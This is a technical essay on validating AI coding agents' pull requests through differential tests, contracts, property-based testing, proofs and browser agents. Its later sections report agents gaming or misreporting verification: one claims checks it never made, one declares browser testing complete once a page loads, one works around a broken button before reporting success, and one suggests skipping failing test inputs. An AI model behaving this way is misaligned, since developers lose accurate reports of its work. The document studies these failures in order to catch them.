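The coding agent replaced these four lines with `total = goods + 1000`. A cart of 4,000 cents runs the only new line, so a tool that measured only the head version would report 100% coverage for this part of the change. But the cart runs only three of the four old lines, so the union coverage is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1), or 80%. DiffTestGen would then request a test that runs `shipping = 0`, which needs a cart of at least 10,000 cents. But if the programmer had written the old rule on one line, even a small cart would have run it, so it also makes sense to test values on both sides of every limit in the old code, such as 9,999 and 10,000.

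Most of the extra differences were harmless. In 70 pull requests, only DiffTestGen found a difference. Hu and colleagues gave a sample of those differences to Testora's classifier, which flagged seven pull requests as regressions, five of them correctly.

Tests can also miss a regression because they mostly cover new behavior. Fu and colleagues give an example from yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos. A pull request added a check for broken Vimeo links in posts on the website Patreon. The check couldn't read the special form in which yt-dlp stored these links, so it also rejected links that worked. A tester who tried only broken links would have seen the new feature behave correctly.

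ORION, the tool by Fu and colleagues, makes a model write two lists before it writes any tests, one of behaviour that should change and one of behaviour that should stay the same. For yt-dlp, the second list included posts with working Vimeo videos. ORION's test for such a post passed on the base version and failed on the head version.

The researchers tested ORION on 154 real pull requests, half of which had introduced a regression that developers later identified. The counts below are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

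| Tool | Regressions detected, out of 77 | False alarms, out of 77 clean pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | 49 | 34 |
| Claude Code | 32 | 13 |
| Testora | 18 | 16 |
| Codex | 14 | 10 |

ORION detected the most regressions but also raised the most false alarms. The researchers asked Claude Code and Codex, two general coding agents, to judge each pull request from its text and code. These agents used different models from ORION and Testora, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each method. False alarms would make up a larger share of ORION's reports in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of pull requests contain a regression.

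Fu and colleagues ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged pull requests and found nine reproducible bugs, eight of which the projects' maintainers confirmed. Each check took about 15 minutes. Fu and colleagues recommend using ORION as an assistant, with a developer reviewing its findings, and not letting it block merges.

### Old bugs and new features

Comparing the two versions can't reveal a fault they share. Suppose the shop has always accepted negative quantities, so a customer can lower the total by ordering minus one of something. If the head version accepts them too, the totals match and the validator finds no difference. To look for such faults separately, Harman and colleagues suggest having a tool delete an old function, put it back as if it were a new pull request, and test it against the behaviour described in the documentation and earlier pull requests. This works only if someone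 described the right behaviour.

The base version can't supply the expected results for a new feature. The base shop, for instance, has no coupons and so no correct total for SAVE10. A validator can still compare the two versions on the parts of the old checkout that the feature touches. If the new coupon field is left empty, every cart should have the same total as in the base version.

### Changes that clash after merging

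Two pull requests can each pass every comparison with the base version and still cause a fault together. Suppose another agent adds gift cards to the shop while the coupon change awaits review. A card worth 10,000 cents costs 10,000 and ships free. After the author merges both changes, a customer can use SAVE10 to buy the card for 9,000 cents and then spend 10,000. Neither pull request had this fault on its own, because it requires both coupons and gift cards.

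Version-control software warns about a conflict when two changes edit the same or neighbouring lines, so it would miss this one if the agents worked in different files. *RefFilter* (2025) defines a semantic conflict as one in which independently correct changes lead to unintended behaviour once combined. Researchers look for these conflicts by comparing four versions: the base, the base with each change alone, and the merged program. The changes interfere if the merged program fails to preserve a result that one change introduced or that neither altered. Here, the gift-card change set the price at 10,000 cents, which the merged shop no longer always charges.

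Interference doesn't prove there is a mistake, because the shop may want to discount gift cards, but it gives the validator a specific question to ask. *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM* (2025) finds that tests written by language models can reveal some of these conflicts, which may otherwise stay hidden for several versions.

A merge queue reduces the risk by testing each pull request on top of those already accepted. If the gift card change merges first, the validator rebuilds the coupon change with gift cards included. This catches a clash only if some test uses both features. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because 200 open pull requests, about a day's output from the coding agents at Abnormal AI, form 19,900 pairs.

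*BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can manage such a queue. It uses 581 pull requests written for 18 real projects, with deliberate relationships between them, including conflicts and changes that work only together. The public tests missed 12% to 42% of these relationships, depending on the project. An agent had to choose which pull requests to merge, and in what order, to safely merge as many as possible.

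Simple programs that merged whatever passed the public tests never produced a safe result for a whole queue. Agents using six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, found a complete and correct solution in eight of 324 attempts, and 226 attempts ended with an unsafe merge. The agents nearly always respected the relationships between changes that they had written down, but on average they identified only 35–58% of the important ones, depending on the model. Xiong and colleagues deliberately filled the queues with difficult combinations, so these results don't show how often changes clash in ordinary projects.

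For the shop, the validator could look at the features merged since the coding agent started work and ask a model which of them a coupon might affect. It could then rebuild the coupon change on the latest code, try SAVE10 on a gift card and ask the author whether 9,000 cents is the right price.

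## Checking whether the change breaks a contract

Although the base shop has no coupons, totals with SAVE10 must still follow its existing rules, including the documented rule that every total is a whole number of cents. SAVE10 takes 10% off goods and shipping, so a cart with 8,000 cents of goods costs 8,100 cents, which is valid. A cart with 8,005 cents of goods costs 9,005 before the discount and 8,104.5 after it, which breaks the rule. A validator can report this fault even if it has no rule for whether the right total is 8,104 or 8,105.

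The whole-cents rule is a contract between the checkout and the code that calls it. The rule applies to every cart, so nobody has to work out a separate expected answer for each test.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

The usual vocabulary comes from Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares calling a function to hiring a courier. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must then deliver it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier has no obligation to deliver it.

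Software contracts have three parts:

- A **precondition** is what the caller must ensure before the call. For the function that applies coupons, the value of the goods must be a whole number of cents and can't be negative.
- A **postcondition** is what the function must ensure when it finishes. The total must be a whole number of cents, no higher than the price without the coupon.
- An **invariant** is a condition on stored data that must hold before and after every operation that callers can use. In each saved order, the total must equal goods plus shipping minus discount. Code may break this briefly in the middle of an operation, for example between changing the goods and recalculating the total.

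These definitions also show which code has the bug. If the precondition doesn't hold, the bug is in the caller. If it holds but the postcondition fails, the bug is in the function. An operation that makes valid data invalid also has a bug. A validator that finds a total of 8,104.5 should therefore check what the function received. The coupon function is wrong if the cart page sent 8,005 cents, but the page is wrong if it sent 8,005.5.

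Meyer concludes that a function should never test its own precondition, because duplicate checks add code and therefore bugs. This is reasonable advice for functions that one team both writes and calls, but a server that accepts requests from strangers still has to check those requests.

### Contracts in ordinary software

Few programmers write contracts in Meyer's form, but most projects have them in other places.

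| Kind of contract | Example in the shop | Who is at fault if it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The coupon function takes and returns whole numbers | The caller for a wrong input, the function for a wrong result |
| Interface schema, a description of the messages two programs exchange | A checkout reply has a field `total` containing an integer | Whichever program sent the wrong message |
| Database constraint | No order has a negative total | The code that wrote the order |
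| Documented error | An unknown code produces "invalid coupon" and leaves the cart unchanged | The checkout if it does anything else, the caller if it ignores the error |
| Promise between services | The shop sends whole cents, and the payment company charges each order once | The shop for a fractional amount, the payment company for a double charge |

The last column applies only if the contract is up to date. If the coupon change adds an order status called "discounted" but the database constraint accepts only the older statuses, the coding agent should have updated the constraint.

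Some of these contracts are weaker than they look. In TypeScript, a popular language for web shops, the usual type for an amount is `number`, which allows fractions. Some databases round 8,104.5 without warning to fit a whole-number column instead of rejecting it. The saved order then looks correct, although the shop asked the payment company for an amount that included half a cent.

A database constraint can also catch a fault that a check in the code misses. Suppose each customer may use SAVE10 once, and a customer checks out in two browser windows at the same time. Both requests check the coupon before either has marked it as used, so both apply it. Meyer describes the same problem with two programs that add items to a nearly full queue. A database rule that allows only one row per customer and coupon stops the second use.

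Documented errors deserve extra attention when an AI wrote the change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) finds that more than half of agents' pull requests that change testable code include no test changes. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects and only 27.0% in Python projects, and they often missed error-handling code.

### Detecting a violation while the program runs

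The most direct method is an assertion, a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false:

```
def apply_coupon(goods, shipping, percent):
    assert goods >= 0 and goods == int(goods)
    total = (goods + shipping) * (100 - percent) / 100
    assert total == int(total)
    return total
```

The first assertion checks the precondition and the second checks the postcondition. With 8,005 cents of goods, the second fails inside the function containing the bug, which is much easier to debug than a complaint from the payment company. Assertions also run during tests unrelated to coupons, so a browser agent testing only the address form will trigger the failure if its cart happens to contain 8,005 cents of goods and a coupon.

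Programmers can usually turn assertions off to save time. By default, Eiffel checked only preconditions, on the assumption that a general-purpose library is mostly reliable but a new program calling it may pass it bad values. In an AI-written change, the new function itself may be wrong, so the validator should also check postconditions and invariants. Python skips all assertions when run with the `-O` option, so the validator must ensure the sandbox doesn't use it.

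A schema validator checks the messages between programs by recording each real request and response during a run and comparing it with the schema. This catches faults that occur after the function has finished, such as the server dropping the `total` field when it assembles the reply. The validator should use the base version's schema as well as the new one. Otherwise a coding agent could change the type of `total` from "integer" to "number" in the same pull request, and the fractional totals would pass.

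The validator can also run the callers' tests against the head version. Suppose an accounting program reads the shop's orders, and one of its tests adds up a day's sales. If that test passes with the base shop and fails with the head shop, the change has affected a real caller. This works only if the test contacts the head version. Many callers' tests replace the shop with a mock, so they will pass whatever the coding agent did to the shop.

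### Trying one rule on many inputs

The coding agent's tests use carts of 4,000, 8,000 and 10,000 cents because people tend to choose round numbers, and so do models trained on their code. With a 10% discount, the total is a whole number of cents only if the price before the discount is a multiple of ten. Shipping costs 1,000 cents or nothing, so a cart passes if its goods add up to a multiple of ten cents and fails otherwise. Even a thousand tests with round numbers would miss this fault, which affects nine out of ten possible amounts.

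Property-based testing avoids this by generating the inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define a property as a condition that must hold for every input in a stated range. The condition serves as the test's oracle, and a generator produces valid inputs to check it on. With Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, the shop's test could look like this:

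```
@given(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=20000))
def test_total_is_whole(goods):
    total = checkout_total(goods, "SAVE10")
    assert total == int(total)
```

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If it picked amounts evenly from this range, the first would have a 90% chance of revealing the fault, and the first three together would have a 99.9% chance. Once an input fails, Hypothesis searches for a simpler one that also fails. Here it would probably report a cart with 1 cent of goods, which costs 1,001 cents before the discount and 900.9 cents after it.

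In symbols, the test looks for exceptions to this statement:

for every input x: if pre(x) is true, then post(x, f(x)) is true

Here f is the function, pre is its precondition and post is its postcondition. A single input x that meets the precondition but produces an output that fails the postcondition proves that the code violates the contract as written. Passing tests are much weaker evidence because each one covers only the input it used, although if the inputs are chosen at random, statistics can give a likely upper bound on how often similar inputs fail.

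The counterexample has to satisfy the precondition. If the shop's documentation said that all prices are multiples of ten cents, a cart of 8,005 cents would violate it, and the failure would be a false alarm. The validator might still mention the failure, because it could become a real fault if the shop added a price that isn't a multiple of ten cents.

A generator can also miss the inputs that trigger a bug. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries, choosing ones that the libraries' own tests missed and that generic random inputs rarely trigger. They asked AI agents to read the documentation and write property-based tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most bugs, 83%, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%. When the prompt asked only for a failing test, Opus 4.8 found 39%, mainly because it stopped after exposing one bug.

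Jing and colleagues also examined why property-based tests missed bugs. In 31% of the sampled failures, the agent had set Hypothesis to discard the inputs that trigger the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range was too narrow. When the agent wasn't told to write properties, the most common problems were wrong expected values and a few hand-picked inputs that missed the fault. On the coupon change, an agent might see the test fail at 8,005, decide the input is unusual, and add a line that skips every cart whose total isn't a multiple of ten. A validator should therefore report which inputs a test discards, as well as how many it tried.

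### Agents that look for the rules themselves

Programmers have used property-based testing less than they might, largely because it is hard to think of good properties. AI agents can now propose them. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads a Python module and its documentation, proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests, runs them and decides which failures are bugs. The agent tested a function that splits a dictionary (a table of named values) into chunks, checking that joining the chunks restored the original. The function, from a toolkit for Amazon's cloud, returned the first chunk repeatedly, and its maintainers merged a fix.

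The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 bug reports for 100 packages. The researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% of the 50 valid, but only 32% both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. At the 56% rate, finding each valid bug cost about $10.

Naziri and colleagues ran the same tool with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including databases, compilers and a job scheduler. In a sample of 30 distinct test failures, 9 were real bugs. In a separate bug hunt, an AI agent filtered the failures, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it. They submitted 180 reports. Maintainers confirmed 109, rejected 3 and had not yet answered the other 68. Of the confirmed reports, 65 were new and 44 duplicated other people's reports.

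Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The rest were wrong results, which nobody could have detected without a rule for what the right result was. For example, a function in the database ArangoDB that replaces one piece of text with another returned no value when the original text was empty, instead of returning empty text. The developers confirmed the bug and merged a fix the next day. The agent took the property it tested from documentation in 78% of its tests and from code in 14%.

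The source of the property matters more for a program that an AI has just written than for a mature library, whose documentation users have relied on for years. An agent that reads only the new coupon code could infer that totals may contain half cents. Checking the code against that property would be as circular as copying an expected total from the code. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) warn in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* that conditions derived from a program's code or from records of its runs can inherit its bugs.

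*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources on 25 applications that coding agents had built from requirements documents. One testing agent had to write rules from the requirements before it could open the code. It then used the code to find inputs likely to break those rules, and could add more rules. The other agent saw only the code. Both ran on Claude Opus 5.

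| | Requirements first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Tests that exposed a likely bug | 34% | 13% |
| Likely bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Likely bugs the other agent missed | 56 | 43 |

The two agents found different kinds of bug. Wrong calculations and faults in how data changed over time made up 61% of the bugs that only the requirements-first agent found, compared with 31% of those that only the code-only agent found. Nearly half of the bugs that only the code-only agent found involved badly formed or extreme input, such as a number too large for the database. A team could sensibly use both methods. The applications had no official list of bugs, so a separate reviewing agent decided what counted as one. It also ran on Claude Opus 5 but didn't know which agent had written each test. The two test-writing agents had different prompts, so the requirements may not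 explain the whole gap in the number of tests.

In an earlier trial by the same team, an agent limited to rules from the requirements found fewer bugs than one limited to rules from the code. For the coupon change, the validator should write down its rules before it opens the new code, then read the code for ideas about what to try. It should label any further rule it infers from the new code as a guess.

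### Correct rules that accept wrong results

A contract that every correct program satisfies can still accept an incorrect one. Prasetya and colleagues give the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. The postcondition "the result is in the list" is correct but partial, since it also accepts a function that returns the smallest number. The full postcondition adds that no number in the list is larger than the result.

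The coupon function's postcondition has the same weakness. It requires only a whole number no higher than the price without the coupon, so it accepts a checkout that ignores SAVE10 and charges 9,000 cents for 8,000 cents of goods, and one that charges nothing. Requiring the total to be within one cent of 90% of the full price would reject both faults but still accept either 8,104 or 8,105 cents, because nobody has decided how the shop should round.

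Models often write partial postconditions. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, asked five models to write postconditions for 420 functions from real Python and Java projects. They counted a set of postconditions as correct if it held throughout the project's tests. They then ran the tests on faulty versions of each function, about 24 on average, and applied a stricter standard:

complete = correct, and violated by every faulty version

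On the first attempt, 63% of the sets from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were correct, but only 21% were complete. For GPT-5, the figures were 48% and 26%. Just over half of the incorrect postconditions that the researchers examined misused the notation, and about a third required behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported. When Claude was given a short guide to the notation, 81% of its sets were correct, but still only 28% were complete. In 78% of the incomplete cases the researchers examined, the postcondition did not constrain the function's return value enough.

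Newer models make fewer mistakes with notation, but they get no error message when a rule is too weak. A validator can test its own rules as Zhang and Zhai did, by putting deliberate faults into the coupon function. If a version that ignores the coupon still satisfies every rule, the validator needs another rule.

### What type checks and formal proof add

Some tools can find violations without running the code. In Python, dividing two whole numbers with `/` always produces a type that allows fractions. If the coupon function declares that it returns a whole number, a type checker will report the mismatch even if nobody has thought of a cart with 8,005 cents of goods. Formal verification goes further and proves mathematically that a stated condition holds for every allowed input. A rule written as a property-based test can also be restated for formal verification. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von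 Hippel and colleagues, 2026) translated 2,623 such tests from real projects into 9,415 statements for the proof checker Lean.

Proof can find faults that tests miss. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues in Python projects and used them to check Claude Opus 4.8's solutions. About a quarter of the solutions that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. Giving the model a correct specification raised the share of issues it solved from 85.0% to 95.1%. Asking it to write its own specification brought no improvement.

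The usual problem with the model's specifications was that they covered only part of the required behaviour. The paper reports that 56% passed an audit, but also that 51% of those for solved issues and 92% of those for unsolved issues failed, which would mean that fewer than half passed.

A proof establishes only the condition that someone stated. A proof that every coupon total is a whole number, for example, would hold whether or not the shop discounts shipping. A proof also rests on assumptions, such as that the unchanged functions behave as described and that the version in the proof language matches the code that will run. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right, so as proof tools improve, the hard part becomes writing the specification and checking it with the user.

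### Unwritten contracts and accidental behaviour

When nobody has written a contract down, an agent has to guess it from names and conventions. The agent built by Maaz and colleagues assumed that a function called `easter()` must always return a Sunday. It returned another day for some years in the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that they intended this because the calendar systems differ, though they agreed it was confusing. The agent also reported that `LookupDict`, in the popular `requests` library, doesn't behave like Python's ordinary dictionary. A maintainer had explained years earlier that it was never meant to. In both cases the input really produced the behavior the agent reported, but that behavior violated only a contract the agent had assumed.

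Callers make similar guesses, and their programs may depend on them. Suppose the shop has always listed orders by date, although its documentation doesn't specify a sequence. The accounting program treats the last order in the list as the newest. The coding agent changes the database query to include coupons, and the orders now arrive in a different sequence. The shop has kept its contract, so by Meyer's rule the fault is in the accounting program, but the accounts are still wrong. This is an example of Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, which holds that if a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its visible behaviors.

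The validator should report that the accounting program's tests fail, but not call this a contract violation, because the documentation allows the new order. The author can then restore the old order, which is often the least work, or ask the accountants to sort the list themselves. If many callers depend on the order, the shop may as well document it.

### Deliberate breaking changes

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) defines a breaking change as one that violates backward compatibility and disrupts existing use. It cites an earlier finding that more than 40% of changes to Python packages' public functions are breaking. A breaking change can be a mistake or the purpose of the pull request.

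Meyer offers a precise test for compatibility. He wrote it for one piece of code that takes over another's work, but it fits a new version just as well. The replacement may demand less of its callers or promise them more, but never the reverse:

old precondition ⇒ new precondition

new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition

The arrow means that whenever the condition on the left is true, the one on the right must be true as well.

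| Change to the checkout | Effect on the contract | Existing callers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts postcodes with or without a space, where it used to require one | Demands less | Still work |
| Requires every request to name a currency | Demands more | Fail until they add it |
| Adds a `discount` field to the reply | Promises more | Usually work, unless they reject unknown fields |
| Allows totals with half cents | Promises less | May fail or lose money |

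A validator can apply this test to the base and head versions' schemas without running either, then use the callers' tests to find which callers would be affected. Neither step shows whether the author accepts the effect on callers. If the shop wanted fractional totals, the total of 8,104.5 would violate the old contract but satisfy the new one. The validator should therefore report the old rule, the cart that breaks it and the callers whose tests fail. If the author confirms the change, the usual solution is to offer the new interface under a new version number and keep the old one running until the callers have moved.

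## Testing the running application with a browser agent

In an online shop, the function that applies coupons can work as specified even if the "Apply" button on the checkout page does nothing. To find that fault, a validator has to use the shop as a customer would. Ogbemudia (2026), in *How to Make Your Coding Agent Check Its Work in the Browser*, lists faults that a person would spot within seconds but that the tests did not catch. In one, a filter's setting changed but the page still showed the old data. In another, a change looked saved until someone refreshed the page.

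A browser agent looks for such faults in a loop. It reads the page, acts, reads the page again and judges the result.

### From a request to a verdict

A fixed program starts the head version and waits for the first page to load. The agent then signs in with a test account, though some checks need two accounts. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Focalboard, a project management tool. When a user shared a board with a colleague, the user's own screen looked right, but the board never appeared in the colleague's sidebar. A tester could see the fault only by logging in as the colleague. If a login fails, the researchers' checks report a setup problem rather than a fault in the application.

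Next, the agent turns the request into scenarios. The tool that Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WebTestPilot*, present splits each requirement into steps that have a condition, an action and an expectation. For the coupon change, one step might be:

- Condition: the cart holds 8,000 cents of goods, and the page shows a total of 90.00 with shipping.
- Action: enter SAVE10 and click "Apply".
- Expectation: the page shows a total of 81.00.

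The agent can find more scenarios by checking where else the changed code runs. A customer might enter SAVE10 and then remove an item, in which case the shop should recalculate the discount. Another might refresh the page and expect the coupon to still apply.

The agent can read a page in several forms. A screenshot shows what the customer sees, including a banner that covers the "Pay" button, but the model has to interpret the picture. The page's structure, a tree of all its elements, contains the exact text but also parts that customers never see. Browsers also produce an accessibility tree for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud. This tree is shorter than the full structure and gives each control's type, name and state, such as "button, Apply, disabled". *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes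 CATJudge, a tool that sends the agent a new screenshot after every turn and provides the accessibility tree on request.

An agent can operate the browser by moving the mouse to a position on the screenshot or by writing code that names the element to act on. CATJudge's agents normally write code for Playwright, a widely used tool for controlling browsers.

The agent then compares the page with the expected result, which should come from a source other than the new code. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) instructs its checking agents to recompute the answer from the specification and warns them that a page can load without working. Agents without such instructions may do very little. Ogbemudia received reports in which the agent had opened a page, noted that it loaded and declared the browser verification complete.

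### Fixed scripts and flexible agents

Many teams already run fixed scripts as browser tests. A script makes the same clicks every time and compares the page with expected values. It needs no AI model, and a developer can easily repeat a failure. But it finds buttons and fields by details such as their labels. If the coding agent renames the "Apply" button to "Use code", the script can't find it and fails, even though the feature works.

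An agent can recognise a renamed button by its purpose. Teoh and colleagues compared an agent, WebTestPilot, with ordinary Playwright scripts on 40 test actions after the pages had changed. WebTestPilot found the right element in 39 cases and the scripts in 29.

The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent's judgement varies. The same researchers showed five models a screenshot of a shopping cart and asked each ten times whether it contained only one item. The models gave seven different answers. Small error rates also add up over a long journey, as they do with several mocks. If an agent handles each step correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a 30-step journey without error 55% of the time.

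Scripts therefore suit journeys that must work in every version, such as paying without a coupon, while an agent suits whatever a particular change might have affected. Ogbemudia gives the example of a change to shared code for drawing map layers. The existing tests might cover a few functions, but an agent can work out from the diff that the same code runs when a user filters or resets the map, and try both.

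### Missed scenarios and wrong verdicts

An agent that tests without a script has to think of the right checks and then judge each result correctly. In March 2026, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebTestBench*, measured both abilities on 100 web applications that an AI tool had built from written instructions. For each application, people listed the checks that a good tester should make and recorded which ones failed. An agent then received the instructions and the running application, wrote its own checklist and carried it out. The researchers scored it as follows:

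coverage = needed checks on the agent's list / all needed checks

For the defects, they combined precision (the share of reported defects that were real) with recall (the share of real defects that the agent reported):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Only reports that match a check on the human list count, so an agent gets no credit for finding a defect the people missed.

Step-3.5-Flash wrote the most complete checklists, which covered 66.0% of the needed checks. GPT-5.1 had the highest F1 score, at 26.4%. It found a third of the defects, and about three quarters of its defect reports were false alarms.

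The scores count a check the agent never made as a pass, so recall alone doesn't show why an agent missed a defect. Suppose a shop should accept the discount code SAVE10 once per customer but accepts it twice. An agent could miss this by never trying the code a second time, or by trying it and not recognizing the second discount as a defect. To separate these cases, Kong and colleagues gave some models the human checklist. GPT-5.1's recall rose from 33.3% to 63.4%, so incomplete checklists had caused many of the misses, but it still missed more than a third of the defects with the human checklist.

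The models' checklists were weakest on rules that nobody had written down. They covered 76–83% of the checks on ordinary functions, which the instructions usually described, but only 40–54% of the checks on constraints, such as a rule that two people can't book the same room at the same time. When a model did check a constraint, it had a better chance of noticing the defect, because a violation tends to be obvious.

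Agents did much better when they had complete requirements. WebTestPilot first defines the data it needs from the page, such as a cart's products, prices and quantities. It then reads those values and writes an executable check, for example that the new subtotal equals the old one plus the price of the added product. This lets it compare pages from different steps in the user journey, whereas an agent that remembers only the latest total can't tell whether a discount changed correctly.

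Teoh and colleagues put 100 artificial bugs into four open-source applications. WebTestPilot found 96% of them with 96% precision, while an earlier tool, PinATA, found 69% with 26% precision. However, the requirements listed every condition, action and expected result in order, so WebTestPilot didn't have to generate any test scenarios. In a separate trial, the researchers removed a tenth of the sentences from the requirements, and the share of journeys that WebTestPilot completed fell from 100% to 70%. Rewriting the requirements in another style had the same effect.

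### What newer models find

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao et al., posted October 2026) tested 15 agents using much newer models than those experiments did, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each agent received the code and a running copy of 200 open-source web applications, one at a time. Every application contained a real bug that its developers had later fixed. The instructions named only an area of the application, such as board sharing, and the agent had to find the bug and repair it.

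The best agent, Grok 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, succeeded on 59.0% of the tasks. The table shows how far the agents got on average.

| Stage | Share of runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the feature with the bug | 75.4% |
| Identified the wrong behaviour | 50.0% |
| Found the cause | 43.8% |
| Fixed the bug | 41.0% |
| Also kept nearby features working | 40.8% |

A third of the agents that found the right feature didn't identify the bug. Some never tried the steps that trigger it, and others saw the failure without recognising it. All four agents examined on the Focalboard task saw the colleague's empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment. Claude Opus 5 decided the behaviour was intended, because the existing unit tests didn't expect the sidebar to change.

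Finding the bugs was harder than repairing them. Five agents that had solved 35–52% of the tasks solved about 96% once the researchers told them what the bug was. Extra time helped less. Three agents improved when their time limit rose from 20 to 40 minutes, but raising it further didn't help.

Agents also rarely use a browser unless someone tells them to. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened one on 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. GLM's success rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%, though Luna's fell only from 42.0% to 39.5%.

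The most encouraging result came from checking the repairs. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna step-by-step instructions for using each application, with exact criteria for passing and failing. On versions where they already knew the answer, its verdicts were within one percentage point of perfect and cost about 16 cents per task. The same model had found and fixed only 42% of the bugs by itself, but checking was easier because the instructions led straight to the bug. A validator can use the same approach wherever someone has written down the expected results, as in the list of carts and totals for the coupon change.

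Code is also a better way to control the browser than a simulated mouse. Hong and colleagues had AI agents test 102 applications that Claude Opus 4.6 had built. The best of 17 models, Claude Opus 4.7, found 42.6% of the known bugs on average. They then had Opus 4.7 test the same applications in two other ways.

| How the agent tested | Known bugs found | Reports that matched a known bug |
|---|---|---|
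| Wrote code to control the browser | 42.6% | 38.3% |
| Used the mouse and keyboard | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Read the application's code without running it | 35.9% | 10.6% |

The agent had trouble locating things on the screen when it used the mouse. It reported many faults that never appeared in the running application when it only read the code. Some of the unmatched reports may describe real bugs that the researchers missed, so the last column probably understates precision.

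In the study, GPT-5.4 rejected 94% of the applications that had bugs but identified only 18% of the bugs. A bare verdict is of little use, because a validator that reports only that something is wrong with the checkout leaves most of the debugging to the code's author.

### How browser agents go wrong

Suppose clicking "Apply" does nothing, but pressing Enter applies the discount. An agent trying to complete the checkout may click, press Enter, pay and report success. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in agents that test Android apps and attributes it to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. The agents also tended to attribute failures to their own errors, assuming that a click had missed when the button was broken.

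GUITester divides the work among four models. One plans the steps and adds tests of unusual input, such as an empty search, and another carries out the actions. A third checks only whether each action had the expected effect, and stops the current task if it didn't. A fourth reviews the recent steps, with every click marked on the screenshots, and decides whether the agent or the app was at fault. On 143 tasks with 26 real defects along the way, GUITester reached an F1 of 48.9% in three attempts, compared with 33.4% for the best ordinary agent. Newer models also miss failures, as the Focalboard example shows, so the separate check is probably still useful.

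Agents can also report their own mistakes as application faults. *WebCraftBench* (2026) notes that a check may fail because of either the application or the agent. A click may land beside the button, or the agent may read the total before the page has updated it. Gao and colleagues saw agents report pages as defective because the pages took six or seven seconds to load. Longer waits would slow every run, and the agent could miss an error message that appears only briefly. For the coupon, the validator can wait until the total changes, up to a generous limit, and record the screen throughout. If the total hasn't changed by then, the validator should repeat the scenario from a fresh start before reporting a fault.

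Agents also sometimes misread the screen. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on questions that people find easy. In one, the model had to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When models had to be right on every repetition and on closely related versions of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

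The exam consists of questions that at least one model had failed, so its error rates don't apply to checkout pages. But testing a checkout takes similar skills, such as counting the items in a cart or noticing that a button is grey. An agent should therefore read exact values such as totals from the page's text and use screenshots to check appearance. It needs the screenshots because it can trigger a hidden "Pay" button with code, even when no customer could click it.

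An agent may claim checks that it never made, as Mehrotra reports of an early version of TREX, or claim to have finished when it hasn't. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that had to record one video clip and recorded three. Two other automated judges accepted the run, but VeriCUA's checking agent found the extra clips by looking in the application's media store.

### Evidence that a reviewer can check

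Greptile responded to the false claims by attaching screenshots, logs and video to each finding. A fixed program should collect this evidence, because an agent that chooses what to save can leave out the step that went wrong. A full procedure could look like this:

1. The program saves a copy of the sandbox's database before the scenario starts.
2. While the agent works, the program records the screen and logs every action with its time. It also saves each request that the browser sends and each request that reaches a mock.
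3. The agent operates the shop only through the page, so that it can't skip a broken button by calling the server directly.
4. The program saves the database again and lists every row that changed.
5. The agent writes its report and adds to each claim a pointer to the evidence, such as a moment in the video or a field in a logged request.
6. The program looks up each pointer and rejects any claim that the evidence doesn't support.
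7. For each failure, the agent writes a script that reproduces it. The program restores the first copy of the database and runs the script without the agent.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) shows how the sixth step can work. A program checks claims about exact values against the stored values. A separate model judges claims that need interpretation, such as whether an error message is clear, and sees only the claim and the evidence cited for it. The system rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve.

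Comparing stored data doesn't need a model either. *AgentProofBench* (2026) keeps snapshots of an application's data and the exact rows that changed between them. Its checking programs take the task and the data from before and after it, and return a verdict without calling a model. For the shop, such a program could require that a checkout adds exactly one order and changes no other customer's data.

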